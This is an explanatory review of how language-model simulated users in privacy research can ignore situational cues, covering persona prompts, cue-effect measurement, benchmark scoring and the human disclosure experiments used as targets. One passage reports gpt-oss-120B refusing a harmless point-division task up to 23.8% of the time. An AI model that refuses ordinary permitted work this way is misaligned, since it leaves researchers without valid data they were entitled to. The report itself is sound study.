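# Global Distrust Policies in Language-Model Simulations of Privacy Decisions

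## Simulated users, persona prompts and privacy decisions

Privacy researchers have begun to replace some of their human participants with simulated users, which are language models that answer or act as a described person in a study. One way such a simulation can fail is by following a global distrust policy, in which the simulated user withholds or falsifies information in every situation, even when the people it represents would base their decision on what they see. The phrase comes from *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared simulated users with the results of published human studies.

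### One study from start to finish

One question in SP-ABCBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, is whether people are more likely to enter their real details on a sign-up page when it has a visible link to a privacy policy.

The researchers first build demographic profiles by taking sex, age, education and income from individual records in a public US Census Bureau file. They choose the records so that the mix resembles the population under study, which for the sign-up page is American internet users.

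The persona prompt tells the model whom to simulate. It can consist of the four facts alone, but in most of the designs that Li and colleagues tried, a language model first turns the facts into a biography of 120 to 150 words, addressed to "you", with a name, job, hobbies, family and most memorable experience. They generated the biographies at a temperature of 1.0 to make them differ (temperature controls how random a model's output is). For the decisions they lowered it to 0.3, where the model supported that setting, to keep the answers stable.

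The model then receives the persona prompt, a screenshot of the page, and an instruction to respond "as this person would in real life, not as an AI". It must sign up, either with real information or with fake or partial information. It cannot leave the site, so it can express reluctance only by giving false or incomplete information. The prompt also asks the model to think step by step, so the model writes a rationale, or explanation, with its answer. Rationales are useful for guessing why a model made its choice, but they may not be what caused it.

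Each simulated user answers once. The researcher collects 100 answers to the page without the link and 100 to the page with it, then counts how many in each set give real details. A situational cue is a feature, such as the link, that may change what people disclose. The cue effect is the disclosure rate with the cue minus the rate without it. For example, if 40 simulated users gave real details on the page without the link and 60 did so on the page with it, the cue effect would be 20 percentage points.

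Simulation also allows a comparison that is awkward with people. Someone who has seen the link cannot go back to not having seen it, so human experiments usually compare separate groups. A simulated user can meet both versions of the page fresh. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), a study of simulated survey respondents, uses this to define an effect for each respondent separately:

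τᵢ = g(t = 1; xᵢ) − g(t = 0; xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the demographic description of respondent i, t indicates whether the treatment is present, and g is the model's answer. The average of τᵢ over all respondents is the simulated effect of the treatment. For the sign-up page, where real details are scored as 1 and false ones as 0, that average is the cue effect.

### Four ways to write the person

Li and colleagues compared four kinds of persona prompt, all of which start from the same census facts.

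- A demographic persona is the bare list: "Sex: Male. Age: 34. Education: Bachelor's degree. Income: $55,000."
- A biographical persona adds a life story without asking for views on privacy, so that the 34-year-old becomes Marcus, a warehouse supervisor who coaches his daughter's soccer team.
- A privacy-primed persona also describes the person's general attitudes to security and privacy: Marcus values his privacy but seldom gives online security a thought.
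- A scenario-primed persona comes from a writing prompt that has the particular test in view, so Marcus might be a man who accepts app permissions quickly whenever the app looks useful.

The census record contains nothing about Marcus's feelings on privacy, so the model made up anything that a privacy-primed or scenario-primed biography contains about them. The scenario-primed biography has a further risk, because a model that is given the test scenario can write something close to the answer into the description of the person.

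Persona prompts also don't produce consistent behaviour across models. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a study that gave identical persona descriptions to several models and got significantly different response patterns. Only one model showed the expected result that economists are less swayed than laypeople by how a question is framed.

### Why researchers want simulated users

The main reasons to simulate users are to save money and time. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) gives the example of a team that is designing a healthcare assistant and needs to know whether the assistant may pass a user's mental-health information to relatives, clinicians or government agencies. Asking people is the gold standard, but it is slow and expensive, and participants who face too many privacy questions tire and start answering badly. A simulation could screen designs early, and a human study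 could test the remaining ones closer to release. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) adds that every new combination of design features needs a new pool of participants, so the expense recurs.

Simulation also makes large samples easy to obtain. In *Generative AI for surveys on payment apps*, Takahashi and Park (2026) reran a Dutch survey about payment apps and privacy with 10,000 respondents simulated by ChatGPT, compared with 2,465 people in the original.

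Simulations might also help designers anticipate public objections before they release a feature. In *PrivacyReasoner*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite Apple's plan to scan for child sexual abuse material, which Apple had designed with privacy in mind but suspended after a public backlash over surveillance. They consider the engineering sound and attribute the failure to Apple not anticipating how users would reason about the feature. A good simulation might have predicted that reasoning.

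*Toward Building Behavioral Testbeds for Security and Privacy* (Asadi, Appiah and colleagues, 2025), a conference poster with a short abstract, compares personas to "crash dummies", a comparison it credits to a 2007 paper by John Bowles. A developer would test a planned system on a large pool of simulated people and get back a report of its vulnerabilities. The team collected 128 personas from 35 articles and planned to put them through scenarios such as a phishing email. The personas include ordinary users, attackers and security practitioners.

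This was more a proposal than a result, and the output shown comes from three personas on a single model. The main quality check includes a score that compares the traits in a persona's description with the traits a language model detects in the persona's behaviour. A persona described as cautious could score very well by refusing everything, even where a cautious human would not refuse.

Researchers differ on how much weight simulated answers should carry. Cheng and Wang (2025), in *(How) Can LLMs Enhance Privacy Research?*, investigate language models as "scalable, cost-effective substitutes for human subjects" and are optimistic. Toolmakers tend to propose more limited uses. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, built software that turns a published study into a program and runs it on simulated participants. They offer it for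 inspecting protocols and trying out designs, but rule it out as a replacement for human evidence in claims about people. The researchers who tried *UXAgent* (2025), a system that simulates usability tests of web pages, also treated its data as supplementary.

### What a simulation has to predict

Whether a simulation is good enough depends on what it has to predict, because success at one kind of prediction does not guarantee success at another.

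A researcher may want only the overall pattern in a population, such as what share of people would give real details or how worried they are on average. The field began with this kind of question. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) recounts that Argyle and colleagues coined the term "silicon samples" for model respondents given real people's social backgrounds, and recovered the distribution of opinion in many subgroups. They did not test whether any single respondent matched its human counterpart. Even at the population level, the match can be partial. Takahashi and Park's simulated respondents gave the benefits of payment apps an average score of 3.07 on a five-point scale, close to the 3.25 in the human survey. But they agreed with one another far too much about the risks, with a standard deviation of 0.29 compared with 0.74 among the humans.

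A simulation can match a population's totals and still be wrong about every person in it. If half of the people disclose and half of the simulated users disclose, the totals agree even if the simulation picked the wrong half. Flemings and Annavaram tested nine models on 1,000 real people from five privacy studies, giving the models some combination of each person's demographics, experience with technology and stated privacy attitudes. The best model matched 40.4% of the answers, mostly on four- and five-point scales where a match had to be exact. Fawaz and colleagues reached up to 87% on one dataset with personas built from each person's earlier answers. The datasets and answer formats differ, so the gap does not measure how much earlier answers help, though they probably help a good deal.

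Global distrust can keep a simulation from predicting the effect of a change in the situation. The researcher with the sign-up page mainly wants to know whether adding the link raises the share of visitors who give real details, and cares less whether that share is 40% or 50%. Suppose the link raises the rate from 40% to 60% among humans, while the simulated users stay at 50% on both pages. The simulation matches the human average across the two pages but misses the effect the study was meant to measure.

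In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) simulated a climate-psychology experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries and compared three language models with two ordinary regression methods. The language models predicted people's responses nearly as well as the regression methods, with an average error 1.07 times as large, but their error was 2.10 times as large when predicting how much each intervention changed those responses. Across countries, accuracy in predicting responses was almost unrelated to accuracy in predicting effects (a rank correlation of 0.10).

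Choosing prompts by how well they reproduce responses could make the estimated effects less accurate. When Li and Ji showed models example answers from similar respondents, the responses became more accurate on average, but the error in the estimated effects rose in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. The models were small and well behind the best of 2026, and the subject was climate, so the numbers may not hold for privacy. The same problem can still arise in privacy simulations, because a simulated user that lies on every page produces a cue effect of zero, however realistic its biography.

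### Three theories of disclosure

Privacy researchers have several explanations for why people share information in one setting and withhold it in another. Three matter for simulated users because researchers use them to design tests and write prompts.

Under contextual integrity, the theory of privacy Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, a disclosure is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting the information comes from. A patient who tells a doctor about their depression breaks no norm, but a doctor who then tells the patient's employer does. Tu and colleagues describe how researchers turn the theory into test scenarios by specifying details such as the type of data, the recipient and the purpose. The right answer can differ between scenarios even when the fact disclosed is the same.

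The privacy calculus is the theory that people weigh the benefits they expect from disclosing information against the risks they perceive, and disclose when the benefits outweigh the risks. In the Dutch survey that Takahashi and Park reran, 48.7% of the people who used payment apps saw high benefits and low risks, as the theory would predict. Another 10.0% used the apps despite seeing low benefits and high risks, a mismatch between attitude and behavior that researchers call the privacy paradox. A cue can affect either side of the comparison. A policy link might lower the perceived risk, and a discount for signing up would raise the benefit.

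People don't have the attention to do such calculations on every web page, so they rely on rules of thumb and settle for a choice that seems good enough. This idea, called bounded rationality, goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. Tu and colleagues build a version of it into their simulated users by having the context select the few privacy beliefs that are active at a time. On this account, surface features can matter a great deal. For example, a visitor may find a privacy-policy link reassuring without opening it.

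## What counts as a global distrust policy

Many people enter false names on sign-up pages, so a simulated user that does the same has not necessarily failed. Whether it follows a global distrust policy depends on what it and the people it represents do on other pages. A definition therefore has to treat disclosure as depending on both the person and the situation.

### Disclosure as a function of person and situation

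Flemings and Annavaram write a simulated privacy decision as f(P, q), where P is the persona, q is the question and f is the language model. In an experiment with a cue, the question comes in two versions. Let d(p, s) be the probability that person p discloses in situation s, with s = 0 for the page without the cue and s = 1 for the page with it. The cue effect is then the average of d(p, 1) − d(p, 0) over the group. A simulation wrongly ignores a cue when two conditions hold:

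- the cue effect among the simulated users is near zero
- the cue effect among the people they represent is not.

The researcher should set a numerical threshold for "near zero" before running the simulation. If a change of five points would not affect the design decision, a simulated effect of two points counts as near zero.

These conditions describe insensitivity, which becomes distrust when the simulated users also withhold or falsify information on both pages, so that d(p, s) is low as well as flat. The distrust is global only if it holds across a range of situations in which people's disclosure varies. A simulated user that ignores a policy link might still give its real name for a discount, so a test with one cue can show only that the user ignored that cue.

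*Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) uses a fuller notation for behaviour, Y = f(τ, I, X) + ε, where τ is a person's stable attributes, X is the situation, I is the identity the situation brings out (parent, employee, patient) and ε is noise. Under a global policy, X does not affect the answer. A fixed persona does not necessarily cause this, because the model still receives the situation along with the persona and can respond to it.

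### Five simulations of the same people

Suppose a reassuring cue raises people's disclosure rate from 40% to 60%, and five simulations of those people give the rates below. All figures are invented.

| Group | Without the cue | With the cue | Cue effect (points) | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 60% | +20 | The target |
| Simulation A | 5% | 5% | 0 | Global distrust, if other cues give the same result |
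| Simulation B | 20% | 40% | +20 | Caution |
| Simulation C | 60% | 10% | −50 | Reversed cue effect |
| Simulation D | 0% | 0% | 0 | Global distrust or a floor effect |
| Simulation E | 50% | 50% | 0 | Two opposite fixed policies |

Simulation A fits the definition. Nearly all of its simulated users withhold on either page, and the cue that changes people's disclosure rate by 20 points does not change theirs. A rate of 5% leaves enough room for an effect to show. If simulated users' inclinations to disclose follow a bell curve, and everyone above a threshold discloses, then raising a group's rate from 40% to 60% takes a shift of about half a standard deviation. The same shift would raise a rate of 5% to about 13%, but Simulation A stayed at 5%.

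The same reasoning shows why Simulation D is harder to diagnose. A rate of 0% means that nobody in the sample disclosed. If the true rate without the cue were 0.1%, a half-standard-deviation shift would raise it to about 0.5%, and a study with 100 simulated users per page would more likely than not find nobody disclosing on either. The cue could therefore have affected the simulated users as much as it affects people without changing the observed rates. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), which reruns classic psychology experiments on language models, reports that when none of 120 answers shows a behaviour, the 95% interval for its true rate still reaches 3.1%.

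The task can also produce a floor in disclosure rates. On the sign-up page used by Li and colleagues, a simulated user gains nothing by telling the truth and loses nothing by lying. Before attributing Simulation D's behavior to a global distrust policy, a researcher would want to offer a stronger reason to disclose and see whether the disclosure rate rises.

Simulation B is merely cautious. Its simulated users disclose 20 percentage points less often than people do on both pages, but the cue has the same effect on their disclosure rate as it has on people's. A designer using the simulation to decide whether to add the cue would therefore make the right decision.

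The cue effect in percentage points separates these cases much better than the SP-ABCBench score does. SP-ABCBench scores its behaviour tests by a ratio r, which here is the disclosure rate with the cue divided by the rate without it. The score is 50r when r is at most 1, and 50 + 50 × ln(r)/ln(100) when r is between 1 and 100. A perfect copy of the people in the table has a ratio of 1.5 and scores 54. Simulation B, where disclosure doubles, scores 58. Simulations A and E score 50, and Simulation C scores 8. Simulation D has no ratio because its disclosure rate is zero both with and without the cue. A score of 50 can therefore mean that the simulated users ignored the cue, and in this example it is only four points below the score for a perfect copy.

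Simulation C's users respond to the privacy link more strongly than people do, but in the opposite direction, perhaps because they take a prominent link as a sign that the site collects a lot of data. A designer who relied on this simulation would remove a link that helps. Still, this is not a global distrust policy, because someone who applied one rule everywhere would not disclose 50 points less often on one page than on the other. Li and colleagues used the phrase "global distrust policy" for a run in which simulated users trusted a professional-looking survey and distrusted a casual quiz, the opposite of the human pattern. Under the two conditions above, that run was also a reversal.

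A one-sentence persona can reverse a framing effect. Bose gave gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, described in terms of either gains or losses, and told it that this was a framing experiment. With no persona, the model chose the sure outcome 62 percentage points more often under the gain description than under the loss description. When the prompt described the model as skeptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others, it chose the sure outcome 32 points less often under the gain description.

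The correct direction of a cue's effect has to come from human data, because a cue meant to reassure people may not reassure them. One SP-ABCBench test draws on a study in which an elaborate assurance of confidentiality made people less willing to take a survey. A simulation of that test would have the effect reversed if the assurance made simulated people more willing.

Half of the simulated users in Simulation E always disclose and half never do. The cue changes nobody's decision under either policy, and the overall disclosure rate matches the human average only because the researcher happened to include equal numbers of trusting and distrusting personas.

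Bose found responses that could produce such a mixture in an experiment on returning favours. A scripted peer made a costly request of the model, in some runs after doing it an unrequested favour. Whether or not there had been a favour, the model agreed 100% of the time with a persona described as warm and cooperative and about 0% of the time with the skeptical persona. Bose calls this persona dominance.

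A panel of personas can also pass a check on averages even when its response to a treatment is unknown. Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, had GPT-4.1 play a repeated cooperation game under sixteen one-sentence personas, eight designed to lean towards cooperation and eight against it. Average cooperation fell within a range fixed in advance in three of four versions of the game. Raising the chance of another round from 10% to 90% increased cooperation by about 8 points, but the 95% intervals ran from roughly −17 or −18 to +33, so it is unclear whether the personas responded to the change.

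### Why one answer cannot reveal a policy

A policy is a rule that assigns a decision to every situation, but one answer gives the decision for only one situation. With two pages, one with the link and one without, and two possible decisions, a consistent simulated user must follow one of four rules: disclose on both pages, on neither, only with the link, or only without it. A false name on the page without the link is equally consistent with never disclosing and with disclosing only when the link is present. The second of these is the strongest response to the link that a single user can show.

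A model's rationale for one answer does not establish that it follows a global distrust policy. The model may write "I never give real details online" to explain its answer about one page, then write something different about the next.

Seeing the same simulated user on both pages helps identify a policy, but language models are partly random. A simulated user that decided by coin toss would withhold on both pages a quarter of the time. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) addresses this by having each persona answer both versions of an experiment in separate sessions, twice per version. In SP-ABCBench, each simulated user answers only once, so a policy is always inferred from a group of users with similar prompts.

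Group totals can also mislead. Simulation E would have the same row in the table if half of its users disclosed only with the cue and the other half only without it. Every user would then be responding to the cue, but the responses would cancel out. Shao and colleagues note more generally that an average effect of zero is compatible with nonzero individual effects.

### Loss of variety and blanket trust

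Simulated users often resemble one another more than people do. This loss of variety is easy to confuse with global distrust, because both produce monotonous data. A researcher can detect a loss of variety by comparing different simulated users in the same situation, and insensitivity to the situation by comparing the same users across situations.

Two results from Li and colleagues suggest that variation among simulated users and sensitivity to a cue can each occur without the other. They asked simulated users whether they shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away, on a scale from 1 to 5. Of 759 users with privacy-primed personas, 461 answered 5, 234 answered 4 and 64 answered lower. With scenario-primed personas, 754 of 759 answered 5. On the sign-up page, however, the privacy-primed users ignored the policy link, while the scenario-primed users responded to it. The shredding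 question and the sign-up page are different tasks, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it does show that varied answers to a questionnaire do not guarantee sensitivity to a cue.

A simulation can exaggerate the differences between people and understate how much each person varies across settings. Harry and Feng measured the share of variation in personality scores that lay between people rather than within the same person across settings. Among 1,667 Reddit users with three posts each, that share was about 1% after a correction for noise. (*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), the study that assembled these posts, found 74% of the variation within persons, without that correction.) When Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated the users from fixed personas, the share between people was 91%, or 80% when the prompt also mentioned the setting. Much like the users in Simulation E, the simulated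 people differed from one another but hardly changed across settings. The outcome was personality as expressed in posts, so the percentages may not carry over to privacy decisions.

Blanket trust is the opposite of global distrust, but a simulation that stayed at 95% on both pages would miss the 20-point effect just as Simulation A does. Harry and Feng illustrate both policies with a city that tests the wording of a flood warning on simulated residents. Every wording fails if the persona includes "distrusts authorities" and works if the persona leaves distrust out. A real resident might ignore a text message from the city but leave at once when a neighbour knocks.

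### When a flat response is an error

Blaming a persona for a flat response takes three premises:

1. The people represented respond to the cue.
2. The simulated users do not.
3. The persona prompt caused the difference.

If people respond and the simulated users do not, the simulation is wrong, whatever the reason. The premise about the persona matters because the researcher can use it to identify what to change.

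Some people follow fixed rules, which complicates the premise that the people represented respond to context. A simulated user representing a woman who never shares her location with any app should refuse every app's request for it, and a simulation of a group of such people should show the same refusal rate for every app.

A cue may leave most people's decisions unchanged even when it raises the population's disclosure rate. In the table, the cue raises disclosure from 40% to 60%. If each person's decision on each page is fixed and the cue discourages nobody from disclosing, then 40% of people disclose on both pages, 40% disclose on neither, and 20% disclose only when the cue is present. In a perfect simulation of this population, 80% of users would not respond to the cue, and half of those would withhold on both pages. Finding some simulated users who always refuse therefore doesn't show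 that a simulation is wrong. Simulation A is wrong because 95% of its users always or nearly always refuse, and the users who respond to the cue are missing.

Simulated users may fail to respond to a weak cue because the model does not detect it. The link to the privacy policy, for example, may be too small in the screenshot. A flat response would then be little evidence about trust. A researcher can check whether the model detected the link by asking it whether the page has a privacy policy.

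The cue may also be too weak to affect people much, and then a simulation that never responds to anything can look accurate. Shao and colleagues work out when this happens. Suppose a researcher accepts a simulation if its effect is statistically equivalent to the human one within a margin δ. A simulation fixed at zero will pass whenever

|b| + 1.645 × SE < δ

where b is the measured human effect and SE is its standard error. With a margin of 10 points, a human effect of 3 points with a standard error of 2 lets the permanent zero pass (3 + 3.3 = 6.3). An effect of 20 points with a standard error of 5 does not (20 + 8.2 = 28.2).

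This is common. Shao and colleagues reanalysed 156 comparisons from a collection of US survey experiments, with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. The permanent zero passed in 72 comparisons and GPT-4's predictions passed in 58, including 42 where both passed. To show that a simulation is insensitive, a researcher therefore needs a cue whose effect on people is clearly different from zero.

The third premise fails if the model would have refused anyway. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between its own group and another, a standard test of favouritism. In one version, the model refused 23.8% of the time with no persona, 2.5% with the cooperative persona and 1.9% with the skeptical one. Such refusals come from the model's safety training and are not decisions by the simulated person, so they need to be counted separately. Bose almost missed them because the software did not recognise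 their curly apostrophes and classified them as unreadable output.

The remedy is to run both pages without a persona as well. If the model goes from 40% to 60% between the pages without a persona but stays at 5% with one, the persona has removed a 20-point effect. If the model also stays at 5% without a persona, the simulation is still wrong, but rewriting the biographies may not fix it. Flemings and Annavaram found that models without a persona usually based their answers on an average user and general privacy norms, which suggests that blanket refusal is not the usual default, at least for the chatbot and AI-agent questions in their study.

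Even a clear difference between the two runs can be attributed only to the persona text as a whole. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) warns that changing one attribute stated in a prompt can alter others left unstated. A biography that makes Marcus careful about privacy might also lead the model to treat him as older or more suspicious of strangers. Incidental wording can matter too. When Harry and Feng simulated a study of clinical-trial advertisements, their fixed personas matched the direction of five of the six published effects they were testing, but matched none after they added one neutral sentence about the advertisement's theme.

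## How far people's disclosure depends on the situation

A simulated user is wrong to ignore a cue only if the people it represents respond to that cue. Five of the eleven behaviour tests in SP-ABCBench come from four sets of human experiments, which varied the look of a survey page, people's control over publication, what they believed others had admitted, and promises of confidentiality. Participants responded to the cues in all four sets, but some effects are small, and the effect of promising confidentiality depends on the survey's topic.

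### Casual and professional pages

People may reveal more on a page that looks less trustworthy. In *Strangers on a Plane*, John, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2011) asked 200 students at Carnegie Mellon University whether they had ever done any of 15 sensitive things, such as driving drunk or peeking at someone else's email. The questions were the same for everyone, but each student saw one of three page designs. The professional page had the university crest and was labeled as an Executive Council survey. The casual page had the title "How BAD Are U???" in red and a cartoon devil. The neutral page had plain black text on white.

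Another 30 students, who only rated the designs, thought the casual page much less secure than the professional one. Yet students admitted to 28% of the behaviours on the casual page, compared with 21% on the neutral page and 17% on the professional one. The neutral and professional pages did not differ significantly, so John and colleagues concluded that the casual design had made people less cautious. Students who saw it also reported being less worried about privacy and less tempted to deny things they had done.

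John and colleagues repeated the comparison twice. The table gives the admission rates for sensitive questions.

| Participants | Professional page | Casual page | Difference (points) | Average ratio per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 students | 17% | 28% | 11 | 1.98 |
| 180 students | 26% | 33% | 7 | 1.52 |
| 769 people near two campuses | 29% | 33% | 4 | 1.17 |

The last row covers only the participants whom the researchers had not first prompted to think about privacy. The effect shrank each time, as often happens when a small first study overestimates it. The questions and participants also changed, but the 4-point difference from the largest sample is probably the safest guide to what a simulation should reproduce.

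The ratio of 1.98 exaggerates the overall change because it is the average of 15 ratios, and a few rare behaviours with high ratios raise the average. For example, 4.7% of students on the professional page and 19.7% on the casual page admitted to secretly watching someone undress, a ratio of 4.2. Dividing the overall rates gives 1.65.

On the other hand, differences in admissions understate the cue effect on disclosure, because people who never did something have nothing to admit. If a share t of people have done it, a share d of those disclose it, and nobody confesses falsely, then

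admission rate = t × d

If 40% of the students had done the average behaviour on the list, admission rates of 17% and 28% would mean that 43% and 70% of those with something to admit disclosed it. The cue effect would then be about 27 points instead of 11, but the ratio between the two rates would stay the same, because both are divided by the same 40%. The SP-ABCBench prompt states that the simulated user did everything on the survey, so the benchmark's disclosure rates are not comparable with the human admission rates, although the ratios are.

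The casual page affected only some kinds of disclosure. It did not significantly change answers to harmless questions, such as whether people knew who their state senators were. About the same share of the 200 students left an email address on the casual page (38.0%) as on the professional one (38.5%), though only 18.8% did so on the neutral page, for no obvious reason. A simulated user that is equally likely to leave an email address on the casual and professional pages would match these students.

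The wording of a question can have a similar effect. In another experiment, John and colleagues gave 890 visitors to the *New York Times* website an ethics quiz. Half had to say directly whether they had done each thing. The others rated how unethical it was, using one scale if they had ever done it and another if they never had, so their choice of scale revealed the answer. The indirect version raised admissions of sensitive behaviours from 19% to 24%. Admissions of cheating on taxes rose from 12.9% to 21.7%, but those of sex with a friend's partner fell from 15.5% to 11.4%. That fall was not statistically significant, but a test with only that question could have suggested that indirect wording reduces admissions.

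John and colleagues also examined what happens when people are already thinking about privacy. Before the survey, some of the 769 participants sorted emails into phishing and ordinary spam, while others sorted pictures of fish into endangered and safe species. The casual page raised admissions among those who had sorted fish but made no difference among those who had sorted emails. The evidence for this contrast is weak, because the test statistic of 3.91 was barely above the 3.86 needed for significance at the 5% level.

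If the contrast is real, thinking about phishing stopped the page from affecting what people admitted. The phishing task did not, however, significantly lower admissions overall. A privacy-primed simulated user that treats both pages alike would therefore have a human parallel, but one that withholds nearly everything would not.

### Control over publication

People also disclose more when they feel in control of what happens to their answers, even if the control does little to protect them. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2012) told 132 students that their survey answers would become profiles on a new campus networking site. They told one group that the site would publish every profile and the other that it would publish a random half.

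The random draw made answering safer by halving the chance that anyone would see a student's answers. But students facing the draw answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% among those certain of publication. The 95% interval for this 19-point difference, calculated from the reported test statistic, runs from about 10 to 28 points. Brandimarte and colleagues think people focus on whether they control the release of information and neglect what others may do with it afterwards.

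The draw reduced answers to intrusive questions more than answers to harmless ones. If the students had made less effort because their answers might never appear, that would not explain this difference well. Brandimarte and colleagues also checked for a loss of effort by counting the words in answers to open-ended questions. They found no significant difference between the groups, though with only 132 participants they could have missed a modest loss.

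In a follow-up with 200 students, the researchers also varied whether faculty could see the profiles. When publication was uncertain, students answered fewer intrusive questions if faculty could read them. The researchers report that this effect was smaller when publication was certain, as if the feeling of control had distracted students from who could see their answers. How much of the effect remained is unclear, because the reported test statistic (t = 0.864) does not match its p-value (0.052).

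SP-ABCBench draws on a version that gave people more control instead of less. Brandimarte and colleagues asked 134 people ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour such as stealing and taking drugs. For one group, answering a question gave the researchers permission to publish the answer. Other groups had to tick a box to give permission, either once for the whole survey or once for each question. Everyone who got the single box ticked it. One of these groups could also allow the researchers to publish their sex, age and country of birth, and every member did, although those details make a person much easier to identify.

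In a regression, willingness to disclose was 0.25 higher with the single box than with no box, and 0.36 higher with a box for each question. If the scale is the share of questions, as in the earlier studies, those are increases of 25 and 36 percentage points. Nobody used the one new option the single box gave them, which was to answer without being published, but having it seems to have made people more forthcoming.

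### What other people admit

People are more willing to admit something when they think others have admitted it. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2011), in *The Impact of Relative Standards on the Propensity to Disclose*, told survey respondents what earlier respondents had supposedly disclosed. NBC News reported that people who thought others were admitting to bad behaviour were 27% more likely to reveal intimate details themselves. This is a relative increase, so a rate of 20% would rise by about 5 percentage points and a rate of 50% by about 14.

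Acquisti and colleagues found that the information changed how uncomfortable people felt about answering the questions, but not what they thought the questions meant.

They also found that people disclosed more when a survey began with its most intrusive questions and became milder than when it started mildly and became more intrusive. After a very personal question, the next one seems less intrusive. Similar people can therefore respond differently to the same request, depending on what came before it.

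Another research group, Ackfeld and Güth (2023), found in *Personal Information Disclosure under Competition for Benefits* that rewards made people share more personal information, and that comparison with peers raised sharing further. The increase came from people who had disclosed less at first, and they also reported feeling more compelled to share. This suggests that some initially reserved people respond strongly to what others do. The study is not a direct replication, because competing for a reward is different from reading what strangers have admitted.

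### Promises of confidentiality

Promising to protect people's answers can make them less willing to answer. Hippler, Schwarz and Singer (1990) describe three West German experiments in *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen* ("the influence of data-protection assurances on willingness to take part in surveys"). These appear to be the experiments that they published in English in 1992 and that SP-ABCBench uses.

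In 1988, researchers wrote to 198 randomly chosen voters in the town of Viernheim, inviting them to take part in a survey called "Citizens 1988". Half of the letters included an explicit promise of confidentiality and a leaflet on data protection. The researchers excluded people who had moved, died or could not be reached by telephone, which left 125. Of those who got the plain letter, 41.9% agreed to take part, compared with 22.2% of those who got the promise. The difference is about 20 percentage points, but because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4 to 36.

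The effect on actual participation was less clear. People who had agreed despite the promise returned the questionnaire more often (12 of 14) than those who had agreed after the plain letter (16 of 26). Overall, 25.8% of people returned it after the plain letter and 19.0% after the promise. Hippler and colleagues call this difference marginally significant, but a chi-squared test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.36, which is no real evidence of a difference.

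A small experiment with 48 students suggests why the promise deterred people. Students who received the data-protection leaflet expected more questions they would dislike answering and thought their data was more likely to fall into the wrong hands. People usually assume that a speaker has a reason for mentioning something, so an elaborate promise of confidentiality suggests to them that the survey will ask sensitive questions.

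On this account, a promise of confidentiality should do harm mainly when the topic seems innocent. People who already know that a survey is about drug use or sex learn nothing new about the questions from the promise, and it may calm them. The meta-analysis *Confidentiality assurances and response* supports part of this account. Across the experimental literature, stronger assurances did not generally improve response, but they produced a small, statistically significant improvement when the data were sensitive.

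The wording of a confidentiality promise may matter little. Dillman, Singer and Clark sent census questionnaires to 30,000 American households and found no significant difference in returns between two confidentiality promises. A notice that response was mandatory raised returns significantly. Because the experiment compared one promise with another, it does not show whether removing the promise would have changed returns.

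Other forms of protection can also backfire. Randomised response techniques let chance partly determine a person's answer. For example, a respondent might flip a coin in private, say yes if it lands heads, and otherwise answer truthfully, so that nobody can tell whether a yes is an admission. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments showing that such techniques can produce lower estimates of sensitive behaviour than direct questions. People worried that others would take an innocent answer for an admission.

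*Strangers on a Plane* also warns that displaying a privacy policy may reduce disclosure by reminding people to worry. The policy-link test in SP-ABCBench assumes instead that a visible link increases disclosure. Both could be right in different settings, because a notice can reassure people who are already worried and alarm people who are not.

### How much to expect of a simulation

Overlapping teams centred on Carnegie Mellon University ran all the experiments on page design, control and other people's admissions, often with students, which weakens the evidence. But the effects of page design and control each appeared in three experiments, and Ackfeld and Güth independently found an effect of peer comparison. It is therefore fair to expect a simulation of similar people answering sensitive questions to get the direction of these effects right. Their size is less certain, especially for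 page design, where the difference fell from 11 points to 4.

The effect of confidentiality promises is a weaker standard for judging simulations. The scenario in SP-ABCBench closely follows the Viernheim letter, including its neutral topic, but Li and colleagues run it on simulated American internet users. The human result came from 125 people in one German town, and Hippler and colleagues stress that a recent dispute over the 1987 census had made data protection a public issue. A simulation in which the promise has no effect might therefore be accurate about Americans. If the simulated users also refuse almost every invitation, their refusals would still need explaining, because about two in five of the Viernheim voters who got the plain letter agreed.

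### Whether some people follow fixed rules

These experiments report averages, so some people may never respond to such cues. Alan Westin, a legal scholar who directed many surveys about consumer privacy, divided the public into privacy fundamentalists, pragmatists and the unconcerned. In his surveys of the early 1990s, roughly a quarter of Americans were fundamentalists and more than half were pragmatists. The fundamentalists sound like people who refuse to share information in any setting.

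Westin's questions were about people's attitudes to privacy, not what they disclose. In a widely used version, respondents say whether they think consumers have lost control over their information, whether most businesses handle it properly, and whether existing laws protect it well enough. Fundamentalists give the distrustful answer to all three, the unconcerned give the trusting answer to all three, and everyone else counts as a pragmatist. A person could distrust businesses and the law and still hand over a real email address for a discount.

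Chris Hoofnagle and Jennifer Urban, in *Alan Westin's Privacy Homo Economicus* (2014), object that the pragmatists are a leftover group. Westin described them as people who weigh the pros and cons of sharing information, but mixed answers to three questions do not show that someone does this. In Hoofnagle and Urban's surveys, many Americans believed that the law protected them more than it did, and fundamentalists tended to be better informed. Some apparent pragmatists may therefore share information because they are mistaken about what companies can do with it. A simulated pragmatist that carefully compares pros and cons would match Westin's description better than it would match these people.

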